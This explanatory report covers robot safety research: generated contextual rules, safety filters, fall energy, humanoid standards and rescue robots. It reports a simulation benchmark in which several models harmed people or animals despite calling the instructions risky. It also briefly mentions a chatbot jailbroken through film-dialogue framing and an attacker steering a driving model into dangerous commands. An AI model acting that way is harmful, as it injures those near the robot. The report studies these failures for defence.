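*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system that generates safety rules for mobile robots as they operate. A model uses the camera image to write a rule, such as staying away from the area around a wet-floor sign. Other software finds the sign in the image and marks the area on a map. A filter then keeps the robot out of that area.

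The team tested CORE on Spot, a four-legged robot, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. In 15 of the 30 trials, the robot's ordinary controller was steering it somewhere it should not go. CORE stopped 13 of those 15 unsafe trips and allowed 13 of the 15 safe ones. A filter that only avoided obstacles allowed all the safe trips and stopped none of the unsafe ones. A line of traffic cones has gaps that a robot can walk through, so a filter that doesn't interpret the cones as a barrier lets it through.

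CORE's four failures all happened in steps before the filter. In one, the model wrote an overcautious rule that blocked a safe route. In the other three, the software failed to identify something correctly or put the boundary in the wrong place. When the boundary was right, CORE always kept the robot behind it.

In a set of 60 simulated runs, CORE succeeded 98.3% of the time when it was given the correct rules in advance, and 95% of the time when it had to work them out from what it saw. Another version used general rules that a language model had written beforehand without seeing the place. It stopped only 16.6% of the unsafe trips, compared with 93.3% for the full system. So enforcing a contextual rule is easier than finding out which rule applies and where.

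The model can also recognise a hazard too late to keep the robot out, as it did in two of the simulated runs. In a separate test, the model that CORE used took about 4.1 seconds to analyse an image. A 30 kg robot reaches the force limit for an adult's chest at 0.43 m/s. A robot walking at that speed covers almost 1.8 m in 4.1 seconds, which is enough to cross a small kitchen.

### Can anyone write down all the rules?

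Many researchers think nobody can write a complete list of contextual rules, partly because there are so many combinations to consider. A home with 300 objects has 44,850 possible pairs and about 4.5 million possible groups of three, without counting the people present or whether the stove is on. Most of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can check them all to find the harmful ones.

Tsai and colleagues describe a hazard that few people would think to list. Someone asks a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. Even if the robot's arm never comes near the pitcher, the cord will drag it to the floor when the robot lifts the lamp.

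This particular accident would be hard to predict, but a broader rule, such as "do not knock over glass", already covers it. One general rule can cover millions of combinations, so the number of combinations is a weaker argument than it looks. The robot doesn't know that lifting the lamp would break the rule. It has to see that the cord passes through the handle and predict what a pull on the cord will do, and a longer list of rules wouldn't help with either. Tsai and colleagues suggest that if the view is unclear, the robot should look from another angle or ask the owner before it moves the lamp.

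Another reason is that people have never written down many of their norms. Adults hand over scissors handles first and turn pan handles away from the edge of the stove, mostly because somebody once corrected them. Models learn some of these habits from text and pictures on the internet, but nobody knows which ones they have missed. A maker could find some of the gaps by watching people work, and the generated constitutions are an attempt to find others.

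The most serious objection is that the robot can't see some of the relevant facts. Someone who asks for the drain cleaner may want to clear a blocked sink or to hurt someone, and may lie if the robot asks why. GRASP Lab mentions a case in which someone got a chatbot to deliver an explosive device, despite the manufacturer's safeguards, by presenting the instructions as film dialogue.

Chest compressions are a good test of this objection. First-aid courses teach people to push an unconscious adult's chest down by 5 to 6 cm, 100 to 120 times a minute. This takes roughly 500 N, well above the 280 N limit for brief contact with the chest, and it often breaks ribs. The compressions may save the life of someone whose heart has stopped, but the same movements would be a serious assault on a healthy person asleep on the sofa. A rule against breaking bones or a force limit would forbid the compressions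 in both cases.

But much of the difference is visible in this case. First-aiders begin compressions when someone does not respond and is not breathing normally, and a robot could check for both. This rule already exists, and it works for members of the public with a few hours of training. A camera can't detect consent, and the patient may have signed an order refusing resuscitation that is sitting in a drawer. But the household could tell the robot about the order in advance, just as it could tell the robot about a peanut allergy. The robot therefore can't rely on cameras alone, but a rule is still possible if it says whom the robot should ask and what it should do when nobody answers.

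### Noticing that a rule applies

A robot's ability to judge danger is useful only if it considers the danger at the right moment, and a test published in November 2026 suggests that current models often do not. This weakens a common reply to the whole argument, which is that a robot does not need a complete list because human cooks manage without one. Cooks have learned to recognise danger, and a model trained on a vast amount of text and images may be able to judge a new situation in much the same way. The high scores on written scenarios support this reply.

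In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models control of a simulated robot arm in 91 dangerous household scenes. They took the hazards mainly from British housing guidance, an international guide to child safety and home-insurance surveys. None of the tasks could be completed safely, so the right response was to refuse. For each instruction, the researchers asked the model whether carrying it out would be risky, and separately told the model to carry it out.

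In one scene, a cat sat in the path of a microwave door, and the instruction was to close the microwave. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered that this would be risky. When it controlled the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat, but it closed the door and hit the cat. The table shows the overall results for six of the models. In the remaining runs, the model neither refused because of the danger nor caused harm, usually because it failed at the task.

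| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused because of the danger when acting | Caused harm when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |

The first column may overstate how well the models recognize risk, because the researchers asked about risk only in dangerous scenes. A model that answered yes every time would have scored 100%. The gap between the columns is still too large to dismiss, especially for GPT-6 Luna and Kimi K3.

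In about half of the harmful runs, the model's notes neither mentioned the victim nor described the hazard as dangerous. Models did worst on poisoning, where they caused harm in 61.1% of runs and refused in only 6.7%. These tasks involved undramatic actions, such as putting a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach. The simulator counted the placement as harm, although nobody swallowed anything, so the 61.1% measures how often the models created a danger rather than how often a child would be poisoned.

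Claude Fable 5.2 missed the hazard less often, but it sometimes guarded against the wrong danger. In one run it put medicine next to a baby while avoiding contact with the baby, a mistake one would expect from a robot that treats safety as avoiding collisions.

Vision-language-action models almost never refused. They are trained on examples of robots doing what people ask, which don't show when to decline. They caused little harm, but only because they could rarely do the tasks. When Chang and colleagues trained one model, π0.5, on further demonstrations that contained no hazards, it became better at the tasks and its harm rate rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. A low harm rate in a robot that often fails at its tasks is therefore weak evidence that a more capable robot would be safe.

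Some of this looks fixable. Reminding the twelve models that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4% across them. A maker could go further and have a separate model check each action for risk before the robot takes it, so that detecting danger no longer depends on the model doing the task. Sermanet and colleagues tried a similar check on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already made a model issue dangerous commands. With suitable instructions, the checking model caught all the dangerous commands.

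A separate check takes time and may flag something harmless, such as a banana. It also relies only on camera images, so it would approve serving peanuts to a guest with an allergy unless someone had told it about the allergy. And an owner can read a constitution before buying the robot, but can find out what a learned judge will allow only by testing it.

### Whether to begin at all

When a robot's action is aimed at a person, the first question is whether the robot should start. A hand on the elbow may steady a frail man or startle him into a fall. Meng and Cruz (2026), in *Initiation Safety*, argue that robots need a separate check before their first social action that is hard to undo, such as a greeting, an uninvited grasp or a step into someone's personal space. Many robots instead score how interested a person seems and act once the score passes a threshold, but Meng and Cruz point out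 that people may look at a robot without wanting its attention.

They built an alternative for ARI, a humanoid that greets people at a doorway. The robot begins with small movements that are easy to reverse. If someone makes brief eye contact, it turns its head towards them. If they keep paying attention, it turns its body. It may speak only after that, and only if the interest score is high enough. The operator can adjust this threshold, so a clinic could make the robot more reserved than a shop would. In a replay of one recorded encounter, the robot would have spoken after about 3 seconds with the usual method and after about 10 with the new one.

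This is a small demonstration, and the worst outcome at the doorway was an awkward greeting. Meng and Cruz have proposed a user study but not reported one, and they defer two actions, reaching for people and approaching them, to future work. The obvious rule for those actions is that the robot should ask before it touches anyone and wait for a yes. People can write that rule now, and it would prevent some injuries.

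A rule that robots look for signs of consent before acting needs an exception for emergencies, and the exception is much harder to get right than the rule. A robot that sees a toddler pulling on a pan handle can't spend 10 seconds looking for signs of consent. Jindal and colleagues asked models to identify the last moment when a humanoid could still prevent the injury shown in a video. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, which is longer than the little over 0.4 seconds a pan takes to fall from a worktop to the floor.

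## Stopping, refusing and recovering safely

Most machines stop and cut the power when they reach a safety limit. This works because a stopped machine is normally in a safe state, a condition it can enter when something goes wrong and stay in without causing harm. A general-purpose robot may have no safe state it can reach, in which case a limit on its movements does little good.

### When switching off is dangerous

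Cutting the power is usually a safe way to stop an arm bolted to a bench. Brakes then clamp the joints and hold the arm in place, so it won't hit anyone else, though it might keep someone pinned against the bench.

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Locking the joints doesn't do much to prevent a fall, since a person who went rigid in mid-step would fall too. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), Prather, Keller and other members of a study group at the IEEE, an engineering association, advise engineers to assume that any locked pose is unstable.

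How a robot can safely stop also depends on what it is holding. If it freezes halfway through draining pasta, boiling water keeps pouring out of the pot. If it freezes with a pan of oil over a lit burner, the oil keeps getting hotter. A gripper that opens when it loses power will drop the pan. To reach a safe state, the robot has to put the pan on a cold ring, let go of it and turn off the burner. This takes several seconds, and the robot has to do it competently just after something in it has gone wrong.

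Refusing a task can also be unsafe once the robot has started it. A robot that declines to pick up a pan of hot oil leaves the kitchen as it was, but if it refuses to continue halfway across the room, it is still holding the oil. At a disaster site, stopping can also mean leaving a victim behind.

### The energy of a fall

Suppose the 30 kg robot from the earlier examples has its centre of mass 0.85 m above the floor. If it falls flat, it releases 30 × 9.81 × 0.85, or about 250 joules. An adult's chest absorbs about 1.6 joules at its contact limit.

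The fall releases about 160 times as much energy, but the two figures measure different things. The 250 joules are the total energy released as the robot falls to the floor, much of which goes into the floor and the robot's own structure. The 1.6 joules are only what the person's chest absorbs, at a limit based mainly on pain. The robot would also reach a standing adult partway through its fall, and the adult could step back, whereas a toddler sitting on the floor would be hit near the end of the fall and could not recoil.

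The speed formula for contact limits gives a fairer comparison. This calculation assumes that the robot is 1.7 m tall, has evenly spread weight and topples from rest like a plank. At 1.3 m, roughly the height of an adult's chest, its effective mass is about 17 kg and the permitted speed is about 0.5 m/s. The part of the robot at that height reaches the permitted speed after a tilt of about 8 degrees, when it has moved only 17 cm. The robot would therefore hit almost anyone it fell on at a speed above the limit. Its head would reach the floor at about 7 m/s.

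Many humanoids are heavier. Prather and Keller give an average weight of 66 kg and height of 163 cm. If its centre of mass is at half its height, a humanoid of that size would release about 530 joules in a fall. All but two makers in their survey use hard shells.

From a lean of 5 degrees, the plank takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor. A robot that still has power can use that time to take a step or crouch. Prather and Keller rank what a robot might do after an emergency stop, a fault or a power loss:

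| Level | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to everything at once |
| 1 | Applies brakes |
| 2 | Curls up, whatever is around it |
| 3 | Looks at its surroundings and moves to a safe state, in some designs on reserve power |
| 4 | Moves at all times so that a sudden collapse would not endanger anyone |

Level 4 is hard to achieve in a home, although it seems like the right level for one. A robot that leans forward to help someone out of a chair will fall towards that person if it loses power. In a narrow kitchen with people on both sides, there may be no safe direction to fall. The lower levels have problems too, because a robot that throws out an arm to keep its balance can hit someone.

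A maker can avoid most of this by putting the robot on a wide, heavy, wheeled base, which keeps it upright without power. However, a robot on this base can't climb stairs, and it may still be holding the pan when the power is cut.

### How a safety filter works

Stopping is easier if the robot begins to slow down before it reaches the limit, and a safety filter can make it do so. One common type of filter uses a control barrier function, a formula for how much safety margin is left.

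Engineers first describe the robot's situation as a state x, which might include its position, its speed and the positions of people nearby. They then choose a function h(x) that is positive when the robot is inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The safe set is every state in which

h(x) ≥ 0

If the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person, and d is the distance between them in metres, then h = d − 0.5.

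The filter allows only movements that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, but the maximum allowed rate falls as the margin gets smaller and reaches zero at h = 0. A robot that starts inside the safe set and always satisfies this condition never leaves the set.

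Finally, the filter checks whether the movement proposed by the robot's main software satisfies the condition. If it does, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter picks the closest movement that does, which is the u that minimises ‖u − p‖², where p is the proposal, subject to the condition on dh/dt. It repeats this many times a second.

Suppose the robot is walking straight towards someone who is standing still, and its main software proposes 1 m/s throughout. The margin shrinks at the robot's speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.5). With α set to 0.5 per second, the filter gives these results:

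| Distance to the person | Margin h | Highest permitted speed | Speed after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 3.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.9 m | 0.4 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot starts to slow when it is 2.5 m away and never needs to brake harder than 0.5 m/s². If α were 2, it would walk at full speed until it was 1 m away and then need to brake at 2 m/s², the hardest that the robot in the earlier stopping example could brake.

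The filter changes the robot's planned motion as little as possible, so the robot can continue its task. If the robot is 1.5 m from a person and its planned velocity is 0.8 m/s towards them and 0.6 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the speed towards the person to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The robot then curves around the person instead of stopping.

If the person instead walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the condition requires the robot to back away at 1.1 m/s when they are 1.5 m apart. If there is a worktop behind the robot, no movement satisfies the condition and the filter has no solution. The robot therefore has to avoid situations in which it will run out of permitted movements, as well as keep each movement within the rule.

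### Reachability and backup controllers

Engineers can find those situations in advance with reachability analysis. They start with the states that count as failures, such as the robot touching a person, and work backwards to every state from which the robot could no longer avoid failure, whatever it did. As long as the robot stays out of all those states, it can still avoid failure.

Suppose a robot reacts in 0.3 seconds, brakes at 2 m/s² and has no room to swerve. It needs 0.55 m to stop from 1 m/s, and about 0.21 m from 0.5 m/s. If someone is standing 0.4 m in front of it, it will hit them at 1 m/s but can stop in time at 0.5 m/s, a difference that a rule based only on distance ignores.

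The difficulty is the amount of computation. With 50 possible values each for distance and speed, there are 2,500 combinations to check. With six such quantities there are about 15.6 billion, and a humanoid has dozens of joints, each with its own angle and speed. Engineers therefore simplify the model of the robot or train software to approximate the answer. Tsai and colleagues describe software trained to predict whether an object will topple or whether a humanoid can still stop. Such software can handle events that are hard to write as a formula, but its predictions may not hold in an unfamiliar kitchen.

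Another approach is to give the robot a simpler backup controller that engineers have tested thoroughly. The main AI model runs the robot most of the time, but before each action a monitor checks whether the backup could still bring the robot to a safe state afterwards. If it couldn't, the backup takes over before the action happens.

For a robot carrying a pan, the backup might lower the pan onto the nearest clear surface and stand still. If this takes 3 seconds, the monitor must keep the robot out of any position that leaves only 2 seconds to do it. The backup doesn't need to be able to cook, so it is much easier to test than the main model.

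Each of these methods can come with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee depends on assumptions about what the robot senses, how it moves and how much time it has.

| Method | Sensing | Dynamics | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Measurements of everything in h are correct, within a known error | Commands change h as the model predicts, and the motors can deliver them | A permitted movement exists, and the filter finds it before the next command is due |
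| Reachability | The robot knows which state it is in | Slips, pushes and loads stay within the range that engineers assumed | The robot responds before it enters a state with no way out |
| Backup controller | The monitor sees enough to predict how the backup would turn out | The backup works with the present load, on the present floor | Enough time remains to complete the backup's movements |

A greasy floor can make the second assumption false. Braking at 2 m/s² requires a coefficient of friction of at least 0.2. If oil on the tiles reduces the coefficient to 0.1, the robot needs at least 0.5 m to stop from 1 m/s instead of 0.25 m. A filter that still assumed braking at 2 m/s² would approve movements that end in a collision, even though its calculation was correct.

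### A new task with a hot drink in hand

Even a filter that works perfectly may enforce the wrong limit. Tsai and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose two tests. Protection validity is whether the current limits still express the real safety requirement. Protection viability is whether the robot can still meet them. Their position paper has no experiments of its own, but the tests are useful because a robot can pass one and fail the other.

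Suppose a robot is carrying fresh tea to someone in an armchair when another resident tells it to pick up a toy from the stairs. The robot must still avoid scalding anyone. If the software attached the rule "keep the mug level and away from people" to the delivery, cancelling the delivery also cancels the rule. The tea is still hot, so the robot fails the validity test. It might bend down for the toy with the mug in its other hand without breaking any limit still in force.

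To fix this, Tsai and colleagues propose attaching a restriction to the object, here the mug, instead of the task. The restriction would stay in force until there is evidence that it no longer applies, such as a temperature reading. They also propose separating the right to request a task from the right to change a safety requirement. A guest could then ask the robot to fetch the toy, but telling the robot to hurry would not relax the rule about hot drinks.

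The robot may still fail the viability test, because it needs somewhere to put the mug and the only clear surface nearby may be a low table beside a toddler. It could go back to the kitchen, or stand still and ask an adult to take the mug. Either would delay the new task without endangering anyone, an outcome the researchers call safe non-completion. Checking for a clear surface before leaving the kitchen would have given the robot more options.

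The drink also limits how hard the robot can brake. When a robot brakes at 2 m/s², the surface of the tea tilts by about 11.5 degrees. In a mug 8 cm wide, this raises the tea by 0.8 cm at one side, and braking suddenly can roughly double that. A mug filled to within 1 cm of the rim would then spill, possibly onto the person the robot was braking to avoid. Braking at 0.5 m/s² would keep the rise to about 0.4 cm even with the doubling, but the robot would need 1 m to stop from 1 m/s instead of 0.25 m, so it would have to see the person earlier.

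Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment that found the same trade-off with a fixed robot arm carrying water. When the controller did not account for the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the arm took only 0.14 seconds longer to stop, at 0.87 seconds, and the tilt was 5.3 degrees. A walking robot would probably have more trouble stopping without a spill, because it also sways.

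Stopping, refusing and recovering safely will need specific attention even as robots become more capable. Better perception and control would help, but any robot will sometimes be unable to finish a task, and it will then still need to safely put down the drink it is carrying.

### Digit sits down

The American company Agility Robotics has worked on this problem in warehouses and factories for several years. According to its *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of its humanoid robot, Digit, had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard: when communication between the two failed, Digit fell over and could hurt someone.

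Agility moved the safety computer onto its robot, Digit, and added a category 1 stop, which brings a machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power. This works for a two-legged robot only if it finishes in a pose it can hold without power. The company still judged Digit not safe enough to work around people and kept it behind barriers.

The fifth generation, Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without them. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, quotes the company as saying the robot watches for people, "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects. In a promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when someone comes around a corner.

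Sitting down is a sensible way to reduce the danger of a fall. If the 30 kg robot lowered its centre of mass from 0.85 m to 0.4 m, it would be less likely to topple, and a fall would release about 118 joules instead of 250. But sitting down takes time and floor space, and the robot could trap a crawling child underneath it. Carrying a heavy box would make sitting down harder, and Digit 5 can carry about 23 kg. Sitting down with a pan of oil might be worse than standing still.

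Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is adding an independent safety system from FORT Robotics. The system includes a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot immediately, and it can give the robot information from beyond its own sensors. Agility's Digit 5 robot is due to ship in 2027.

Agility Robotics' robots have logged more than 65,000 hours in customers' facilities, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence of how the new model, Digit 5, will behave with people beside it. Agility expects homes to require far more advanced technology and more evidence than factories do.

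### A standard for robots that can fall over

The standard that would cover such robots, ISO/CD 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in June 2026. It applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, dates the start of development to July 2025 and describes a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in about mid-2028.

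The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not apply to homes. A restaurant kitchen closed to customers might qualify, but the draft leaves out hazards related to specific hygiene requirements and to dangerous loads such as molten metals and acids. It is unclear whether a vat of frying oil counts as one. The draft also excludes robots if an operator alone controls their speed and direction of travel.

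For household robots, ISO points to ISO 13482. According to Prather and Keller, that standard tells makers to minimise the chance that a robot will overturn and refers them to stability tests for wheelchairs. These tests don't cover a robot that balances itself and can move its feet to avoid falling.

Writing better tests is difficult because engineers usually rate safety equipment by its dangerous failures per hour. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's safety computer provides functions at performance level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. This rating suits a function such as sending a stop command, but Prather and Keller argue that it suits balance poorly, because whether a robot stays up depends on the floor, the load and what bumps into it. A robot can slip on a rug and fall even when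 every component is working. They recommend testing balance by pushing the robot, loading it or making it fall on purpose, and measuring how often it recovers.

### Should the limit be outside the AI model?

Barez (2026), an AI safety researcher at Oxford, calls in *AI robots can go rogue* for "safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right", such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. The case for such layers is strong, because a cleverly worded request may trick the AI model into planning something harmful but has no effect on a speed cap in the motor controller. A limit outside the model is also simpler to test, because it does only one thing, and it keeps working when the maker updates the model. These advantages hold only if the main software cannot bypass the limit.

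An outside filter also depends on perception. A robot can't keep its arms out of the zone around a person unless something detects the person, and Digit 5 uses AI to do this. CORE's failures in the robot trials also came from the steps before its filter. The emergency brake can cause a two-legged robot to fall.

How fully a safety limit can be separated from the robot's AI model depends on what the limit requires the robot to perceive. A cap on motor force needs no perception, and a pressure-sensitive skin needs only to detect touch. A laser scanner can keep the robot away from anything that might be a person without identifying it. All three can operate outside the AI model today. A rule about hot drinks and toddlers can't be fully separate, because something has to recognise both.

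Even then, a separate detector can help if it fails in different situations from the main model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each misses one person in 1,000. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one person in a million. But two cameras may both fail to spot a child under a blanket, and then the second adds almost nothing, so a heat sensor would be a better addition to a camera than another camera.

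Speed is another reason to divide the work. CORE's model needed about 4 seconds to process one image, and a robot could fall over in little more than a second. Tsai and colleagues discuss designs in which a slow model interprets the scene while a faster layer controls the robot's reactions. The slow model could label the mug as hot when the robot picks it up, and the filter could then apply gentler braking and a wider distance without waiting for further analysis. But if the model mistook the tea for cold water, the filter would enforce the wrong limit.

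## Disaster response, where doing nothing also causes harm

A safety limit that suits one place can hinder a robot in another. In May 2018, during the eruption of Kilauea in Hawaii, a drone hovered when it should have climbed and taken photographs. The pilot eventually found that an altitude limit from an earlier flight on the American mainland was still in the settings. Robin Murphy's *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies* describes the case. Murphy is a roboticist at Texas A&M University whose group, the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), had by then worked at 30 disasters.

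That limit only delayed the crew. But someone could die if a force limit meant for living rooms stopped a robot from pulling them out of a collapsed building.

### A trapped person and a fixed limit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person trapped under rubble has a 30% chance of dying if nobody frees them. A robot can cut that to 10%, but it has a 5% chance of seriously injuring them. It has to push on their thigh with 400 N to get them out. The factory limit for steady pressing on the thigh is 220 N, so a robot that always stays within the limit cannot free them.

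A rule that counts baseline risk compares the expected harm with and without the robot. If a death counts as 1 and a serious injury as w, the expected harm is 0.30 without the robot and 0.10 + 0.05w with it. The robot therefore reduces expected harm unless a serious injury is at least four times as bad as a death. Most people would want the robot to try, because among 100 people in this position it would prevent 20 deaths and seriously injure five.

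The answer can change with the circumstances. The table counts a serious injury as half as bad as a death.

| Situation | Expected harm without the robot | Expected harm with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.30 | 0.125 |
| The robot's injury risk is really 20% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A human crew will arrive soon and can cut the risk of death to 12% | 0.12 | 0.125 |
| The robot also has a 5% chance of causing a collapse that kills four other people | 0.30 | 0.325 |
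| The robot is bringing tea to someone at home, with the same 5% injury risk | 0 | 0.025 |

In the second row, the estimate of the robot's injury risk could be wrong by a factor of four and the rescue would still be worth attempting. This partly answers the objection that nobody can estimate these risks accurately at a disaster. But the third row shows that using the robot has to be compared with whatever would happen without it. If people would carry out the rescue instead, the robot should probably wait.

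The fourth row is about harm to others. *Search and Rescue Robotics*, by Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues, describes disaster response as a race to reach survivors while moving slowly enough not to cause further collapses. Because a collapse can hurt people other than the person in front of the robot, a safety rule has to count everyone the robot's actions might hurt, including the rescuers.

### Why looser limits need other rules

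A higher force limit doesn't mean the robot should work faster. In Donaldson's interview *Professor Robin Murphy*, Murphy says that freeing a trapped person takes ten hours on average. One reason is crush syndrome. Suddenly taking the weight off a crushed limb can cause shock and kidney failure, which may kill the person unless they get the right drugs at the right time. A robot could lift a beam off someone's legs without exceeding any contact limit and still kill them by doing it before a medic was ready.

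Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues add that rescuers must immobilise the victim's spine before moving them. A disaster robot therefore needs some rules that a home robot rarely needs, such as "do not remove the weight until a medic agrees". Disaster work needs a higher force limit, but it may also need stricter rules about moving people.

Consent is another difficulty, although some victims can give it. After two earthquakes struck Venezuela in June 2026, rescuers made contact with a security guard trapped in an underground car park and got water to him, according to his wife in CBS News' *Rescue teams in Venezuela race to save security guard trapped under building* (2026). A robot's operator could explain the risk to someone in his position and ask for consent. In many countries, doctors may treat an unconscious person without consent if waiting would be dangerous. It seems reasonable to extend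 this rule to a robot doing what a human rescuer would do. The case is weaker for an experimental robot, since a person who would accept a firefighter's help might refuse the robot's.

Researchers have written little about these questions. In *Ethical concerns in rescue robotics*, Battistuzzi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2021) searched five databases, and only six of the 429 results met their criteria. The papers that discuss safety accept that a rescue can't be free of risk. One draws on workshops with 23 firefighters and argues that rescuers must often balance safety against other values. It also notes that meeting a robot while lying injured and alone under a building could itself be a shock.

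Looser limits for emergencies also give people a reason to declare one. An impatient owner could tell the robot that an ordinary delay is an emergency, and a maker whose product fails the household limits could relabel it as a rescue robot. Murphy's definition of an emergency guards against some of this by requiring an abnormal situation that "the responsible authority" has declared time-critical. This includes a hurricane but excludes a hospital emergency room, where urgent work is normal.

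### What rescue robots do now

Most rescue robots at recent disasters have been used to observe. From June 30 to July 3, 2026, a team searched collapsed buildings in the Venezuelan city of La Guaira with robots that move like snakes and have a camera at the front. A photograph in Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* shows one team member driving the robot from a distance while rescuers and residents watch the camera images. The team had equipment failures and found no survivors, but ruling out a site helped crews decide where to search next.

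The search began six days after the earthquakes. Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues write that people trapped for more than 48 hours are unlikely to survive for long, even in hospital. The team had reached Miami within 24 hours of a request for help but then had to wait for a flight. Arriving earlier would have helped far more than a looser contact limit, because the robot's job was to find people rather than move them.

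Other robots can do more physical work. At a Chinese competition in October 2026, four-legged robots carried heavy loads through mud and debris, and others located people through thick smoke, according to People's Daily Online's *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (2026). One test put a robot dog in a container at around 140°C. These trials took place on prepared courses, so they are weak evidence of how the robots would perform in a real disaster. Fire brigades already use remote-controlled tracked vehicles to carry hoses into places too hot for people. The Paris brigade sent one called Colossus into Notre-Dame in 2019.

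Some researchers want robots to treat victims as well as find them. The University of Queensland's *Paramedic cockroaches* (2026) proposes using swarms of live cockroaches, fitted with cameras and medical injectors, to treat trapped people under supervision. An injection has to break the skin, so a limit meant to prevent pain would rule it out.

None of these machines is a humanoid, and a humanoid would be the wrong shape for most rubble. In Donaldson's interview, Murphy says most of the military robots brought to the World Trade Center in 2001 were too big, and only shoebox-sized or snake-like ones went into the rubble. A general-purpose robot with legs and hands makes more sense in a damaged building that is still standing, where it might have to open doors, climb stairs and turn valves.

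### Fukushima and the DARPA Robotics Challenge

The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident was a disaster of this kind. Murphy describes how operators used small ground robots, built for bomb squads and the military, to open doors, look around and pick things up. These were familiar tasks, but a failure or delay could have had serious consequences.

DARPA, the American military's research agency, organised its Robotics Challenge in response to the accident. At the finals in California in June 2015, robots attempted eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. DRC-Hubo, a robot from the South Korean university KAIST, won in 44 minutes 28 seconds, according to The Robot Report. A team from the Florida institute IHMC took 50 minutes 26 seconds, and Carnegie Mellon's team took 55 minutes 15 seconds.

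The contest is also famous for videos of robots falling over. According to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, IHMC's robot finished its second run with a hip damaged in falls the day before, then lurched through a victory walk and powered down without warning. KAIST gave its robot wheels at the knees so it could kneel and roll. The team's leader, Jun Ho Oh, says in IEEE Spectrum's *How KAIST DRC-HUBO Won DARPA Robotics Challenge* that two-legged walking was not very stable and a single fault could be catastrophic.

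Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* says the robots had improved more than videos of the falls suggest since the 2013 trials, when tethers caught them if they fell, but that people still did much of the work by remote control. Robots have since become much better at balancing. But none of the challenge's eight tasks involved a victim, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a robot could safely free someone.

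### Remote control and lost connections

People still direct most rescue robots. Murphy argues that they will continue to do so as autonomy improves, because many missions exist to let people see and act somewhere they can't go. In Donaldson's interview, Murphy compares a good arrangement to a horse and rider, with the robot finding its own way into a debris pile and the operator able to tell it to stop or back up.

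People can make mistakes when they control robots. Robohub's *An expert on search and rescue robots explains the technologies* quotes Murphy's finding that human error caused 51% of robot failures at disasters. In *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Murphy, Manzini and Peres studied the logs of 34 drone missions after Hurricane Ian in 2022 and found 51 errors, with only three missions free of them. Most of the errors were mundane, such as naming files wrongly, and none directly caused a drone to fail. But four missions produced no usable data, and delays in the others held up information that rescuers needed.

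These figures don't show that autonomous robots would be safer. At Hurricane Ian, errors were split almost evenly between autonomous and manual flying. People still had to choose the right software, set it up and check the results.

The connection between robot and operator can also fail. Rubble blocks radio signals, so many small robots trail a cable. CRASAR's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* notes that a cable solves both the communication and power problems. But in October 2011, the cable of a Japanese robot called Quince failed inside a Fukushima reactor building, and its operators lost contact with it and had to leave it there. DARPA planned for lost connections in its 2015 finals by interrupting the main link for up to 30 seconds at a time during the indoor tasks.

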